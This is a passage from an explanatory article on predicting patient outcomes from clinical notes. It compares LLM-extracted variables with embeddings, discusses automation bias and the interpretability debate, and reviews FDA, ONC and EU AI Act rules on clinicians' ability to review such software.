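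The seven yes-or-no indicators were less reliable, with an average F1 of 0.73 for lung cancer and 0.86 for colon cancer against expert annotations of 50 patients per cancer. When a patient had both a discharge report and other notes, the team recorded "yes" if the model answered "yes" for either. A single false "yes" was therefore enough to make the recorded answer wrong, and a clinician checking it would need to know which document it came from.

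"High-risk status" is the oddest of the seven variables, and its name doesn't specify what the patient is at high risk of. Llama 4 Scout gave this label to 73% of lung cancer patients with stage I disease, the earliest stage, and to 82% of those with stage IV. The team then estimated a hazard ratio for each variable, which compares the death rates of two groups while holding the other variables constant. For lung cancer, the ratio for high-risk status was 0.71, so patients with the label had a 29% lower death rate than otherwise similar patients without it. For colon cancer, the ratio was 1.01, which means almost no difference.

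A hazard ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model labeled the wrong patients. The other variables included "complicated disease course", which probably overlaps with high risk, and overlapping variables can reverse each other's apparent effects. The following figures are made up.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated course | 380 patients, 20% die | 20 patients, 25% die |
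| Uncomplicated course | 200 patients, 8% die | 400 patients, 10% die |
| All | 580 patients, 15.9% die | 420 patients, 10.7% die |

Patients labelled "high-risk" die more often overall, but less often than other patients with the same kind of disease course. A formula that includes both the label and the disease course would therefore lower the predicted risk of anyone labelled "high-risk". A doctor who noticed this would have good reason to object, but couldn't tell from the formula whether the label itself or its overlap with disease course caused the problem.

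The hazard ratios for "mobility impairment" were much more consistent, at 1.78 and 1.79 in the two cancers, perhaps because it describes something a doctor can observe.

The physical condition score, where higher means better, has a similar problem with its name. Oncologists already rate physical condition on the ECOG scale, which runs from 0 for a fully active patient to 4 for one who can't leave bed, with 5 for death. The correlation between the two was negative, as expected, but only −0.36 among 1,657 lung cancer patients and −0.42 among 195 colon cancer patients. The score therefore shares only about 13% of its variation with the ECOG scale in the first group and 18% in the second.

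Some of that disagreement may come from the ECOG ratings, which are quick judgements too. The score also predicted survival in both cancers after the team adjusted for other variables, and it had little to do with the length of the notes, so it measures something real other than ECOG status. A clinician who changed the score to match the patient's ECOG rating might make the prediction worse.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

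People may miss an error even when they are able to notice it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two results: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Omissions from a table of extracted facts can lead clinicians to fail to act.

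In a 2023 randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, more than 450 hospital clinicians assessed written cases with chest X-rays and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing trouble. Without software they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this to about 76%, or 77% if the software also highlighted parts of the image as an explanation. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it to about 62%, and adding explanations raised it only to 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have revealed the bias. A sentence from a note is easier to judge than a highlighted patch of an X-ray, so this result may be too pessimistic for variables linked to the sentences they came from.

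Reviewers do overrule software when their job is to decide each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records revealed by a lawsuit about WISeR, a pilot in which Medicare uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the approval rate to 84%, so reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the software hadn't. These rates don't show how many of the software's approvals or the remaining refusals were wrong. A doctor who glances at a readmission score while signing a discharge note is also in a very different position from a reviewer deciding a single request.

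Suppose a hospital extracts 1,000 entries and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who opens every link and catches 90% of the errors leaves five. A reviewer who opens every fifth link with the same care leaves 41. Occasional checking therefore removes few errors, but it can measure the table's quality well. If the hospital carefully reviews 200 entries chosen at random, it will usually estimate an error rate between 2% and 8%, and it can then decide whether the table is good enough for its purpose. An embedding can't be checked this way because its entries have no correct values.

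### Interpretable by design, or tested thoroughly

If checking helps less than people hope, a hospital might reasonably ask whether it needs a checkable model. Researchers disagree about this, but the two best-known positions are more similar than the debate makes them seem.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions developers should build models that people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model exactly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients, and a doctor can't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful variables. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke prediction model, which Rudin helped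 develop, that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as easy to follow as the scores doctors already use.

Clinical notes are a hard case for this argument because they don't consist of meaningful variables until somebody extracts them. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the extraction. In Essen, the named variables predicted better than embeddings, while ClinStructor's questions and answers had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the raw notes. ClinStructor also wouldn't meet Rudin's standard, since its last step is a fine-tuned language model.

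Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two co-authors argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about single patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary, users often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible for the patient in front of them, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and her co-authors prefer thorough validation. They see a use for explanations across many patients, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing and monitoring systems to catch flaws and biases. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) argues that regulators who require explanations of opaque models currently have to accept explanations added afterwards, which it advises against.

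Rudin and Ghassemi would both distrust highlighted words beside a risk computed from an embedding. Rudin would replace the model with one that people can follow, while Ghassemi would test it properly without relying on the doctor's intuition. The choice depends mainly on whether doctors who can see the inputs make better decisions about individual patients.

Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection to single-patient explanations applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so highlighting a kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised it as one. In health records, inputs such as body mass index and blood glucose have clear meanings, and a clinician can judge whether it makes sense for them to drive a prediction. A doctor who sees that the software treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless may distrust it for that patient.

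This reply works well for named variables but not for embeddings, because entry 212 of a note's vector is much more like a pixel than a glucose value. Words in a note fall in between, since a doctor knows what "home" means but not how the model uses it. The Essen results also weaken the reply for variables that require judgement, because the meaning of "high-risk status" is less clear than that of glucose.

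Other critics compare opaque software to drugs that doctors prescribe because trials have shown they work, without knowing how. Cinà and colleagues respond that medicine does require users to understand some tools, which is why only specialists operate X-ray machines. They add that a hospital can require both validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial.

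The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but a note-based model's input changes when someone redesigns a form, so one good trial is weaker evidence of next year's performance than a drug trial is. A hospital that relies on validation alone has to keep repeating it. That favours variables whose weekly counts the hospital can monitor, though the monitoring helps the people who maintain the system more than it helps individual doctors.

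Accuracy may also matter less than what clinicians do with a prediction. Suppose an opaque model identifies 80 of 100 patients who will return to hospital, and doctors act on half of those warnings. A simpler model identifies 75, and doctors act on 60% because they can see the reasons. The simpler model leads to action for 45 patients and the opaque one for 40. If doctors acted on the same share of warnings from both models, the opaque one would lead to action for more patients. NYUTron's live run didn't tie any action to its predictions, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to reality.

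### The FDA's test of independent review

In the US, whether clinicians can check the basis for software's recommendations affects how it is regulated. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so the FDA's device rules don't apply, if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment instead of dictating it. It must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

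The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in nonbinding guidance dated 29 January 2026. Clinical notes pose no problem under the criteria on input types, since the FDA counts discharge summaries and radiology reports as ordinary medical information. Embeddings and extracted variables differ on the review requirement. The table compares both approaches with the FDA's main recommendations.

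| What the clinician should receive | Short formula on named variables | Embedding or end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, in terms the clinician understands | The list of variables | "The discharge note", without the facts taken from it |
| Missing or unexpected inputs | "Ejection fraction: not documented" | At best a warning, for example that the software cut the note off |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Each value and its weight | At best scores for words, which may not be faithful |
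| How the developers built and validated the software | A description, including how accurate the extraction is | A description |

One of the FDA's examples resembles a note-based model. The software analyses a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and suggests options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the labelling states the purpose, users and patient population. The FDA still treats the software as a device because the doctor can't tell what information it considers from the record or the radiologist's report, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The developers also give too little detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results would apply elsewhere.

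A developer could supply the missing detail about the data for any kind of model, but the other two defects are built into an embedding. The developer could offer word scores as the key variables, since the FDA accepts alternative approaches, but would have to show that doctors can use them to review the basis for the model's output. Named variables don't pass automatically either. The FDA expects inputs whose meaning the user can understand independently, and it is doubtful that a language model's 0-to-100 survival score qualifies.

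A developer can still sell software that fails the test, but the FDA may require evidence first. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* reports that a substantial share of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved were opaque. In effect, the law offers developers both remedies in the dispute. They can let the doctor review the basis for the software's output or submit the software to the regulator.

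Transparency also doesn't exempt urgent tools. The FDA assumes that a clinician making a time-critical decision can't properly review the basis for a recommendation, so software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device even if it shows every input. The time frame matters for prognosis too. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant from a patient's characteristics and published evidence. But it considers software a device if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate. A 30-day readmission risk for the invented patient falls between these examples.

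### Disclosure by the makers of record systems

Hospitals in the United States mostly use federally certified record software. Since January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" describing the model. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from an association of health information managers, lists attributes that include input features, external validation, performance measures and maintenance plans. According to a fact sheet from HIMSS (2024), a health technology association, the rule covers natural language processing and large language models but excludes unsupervised methods that don't predict an unknown value. The rule therefore probably covered a readmission classifier that used an embedding model's vectors, but not the embedding model alone.

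When disclosing a model's inputs, the developer of a pipeline that extracts variables would have to list every variable, while the developer of an end-to-end model that uses embeddings could truthfully write "text of the discharge note". The attributes on validation and performance matter more for the end-to-end model, because a buyer has little else to judge it by.

The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the rule also didn't cover predictive tools that a health-record company's customers built for themselves outside the certified product. It probably wouldn't have covered a model like NYUTron, which a hospital system trained on its own notes.

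In October, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published its final deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic, the rule removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools from 28 December 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

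ONC is probably right about clinicians at the bedside. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the label's real readers are the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety. Many tools inside record systems also fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, ask for them again with every model update, and record how often staff override the software. Asking again is particularly important for variables that a large language model fills in, since Murin's tests showed how much changing the model can alter them.

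### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act instead regulates what people must be able to do with a system. Developers of high-risk AI, which includes most software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device, must make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with suitable training.

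A doctor can ignore a 30% risk from an embedding model as easily as one from a formula. Interpreting the risk correctly is harder, but some of what a doctor needs to know doesn't depend on the model's internal workings. For example, a doctor who sees an 82% risk from NYUTron needs to know that the model counts planned readmissions and gives them its highest scores. Good instructions could explain that, but a doctor would need something like a table of extracted variables with links to the note to discover that the model had missed "CT neg" for one patient. The table's developers would have to disclose its limits just as clearly, including how often it omits information.

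The duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.
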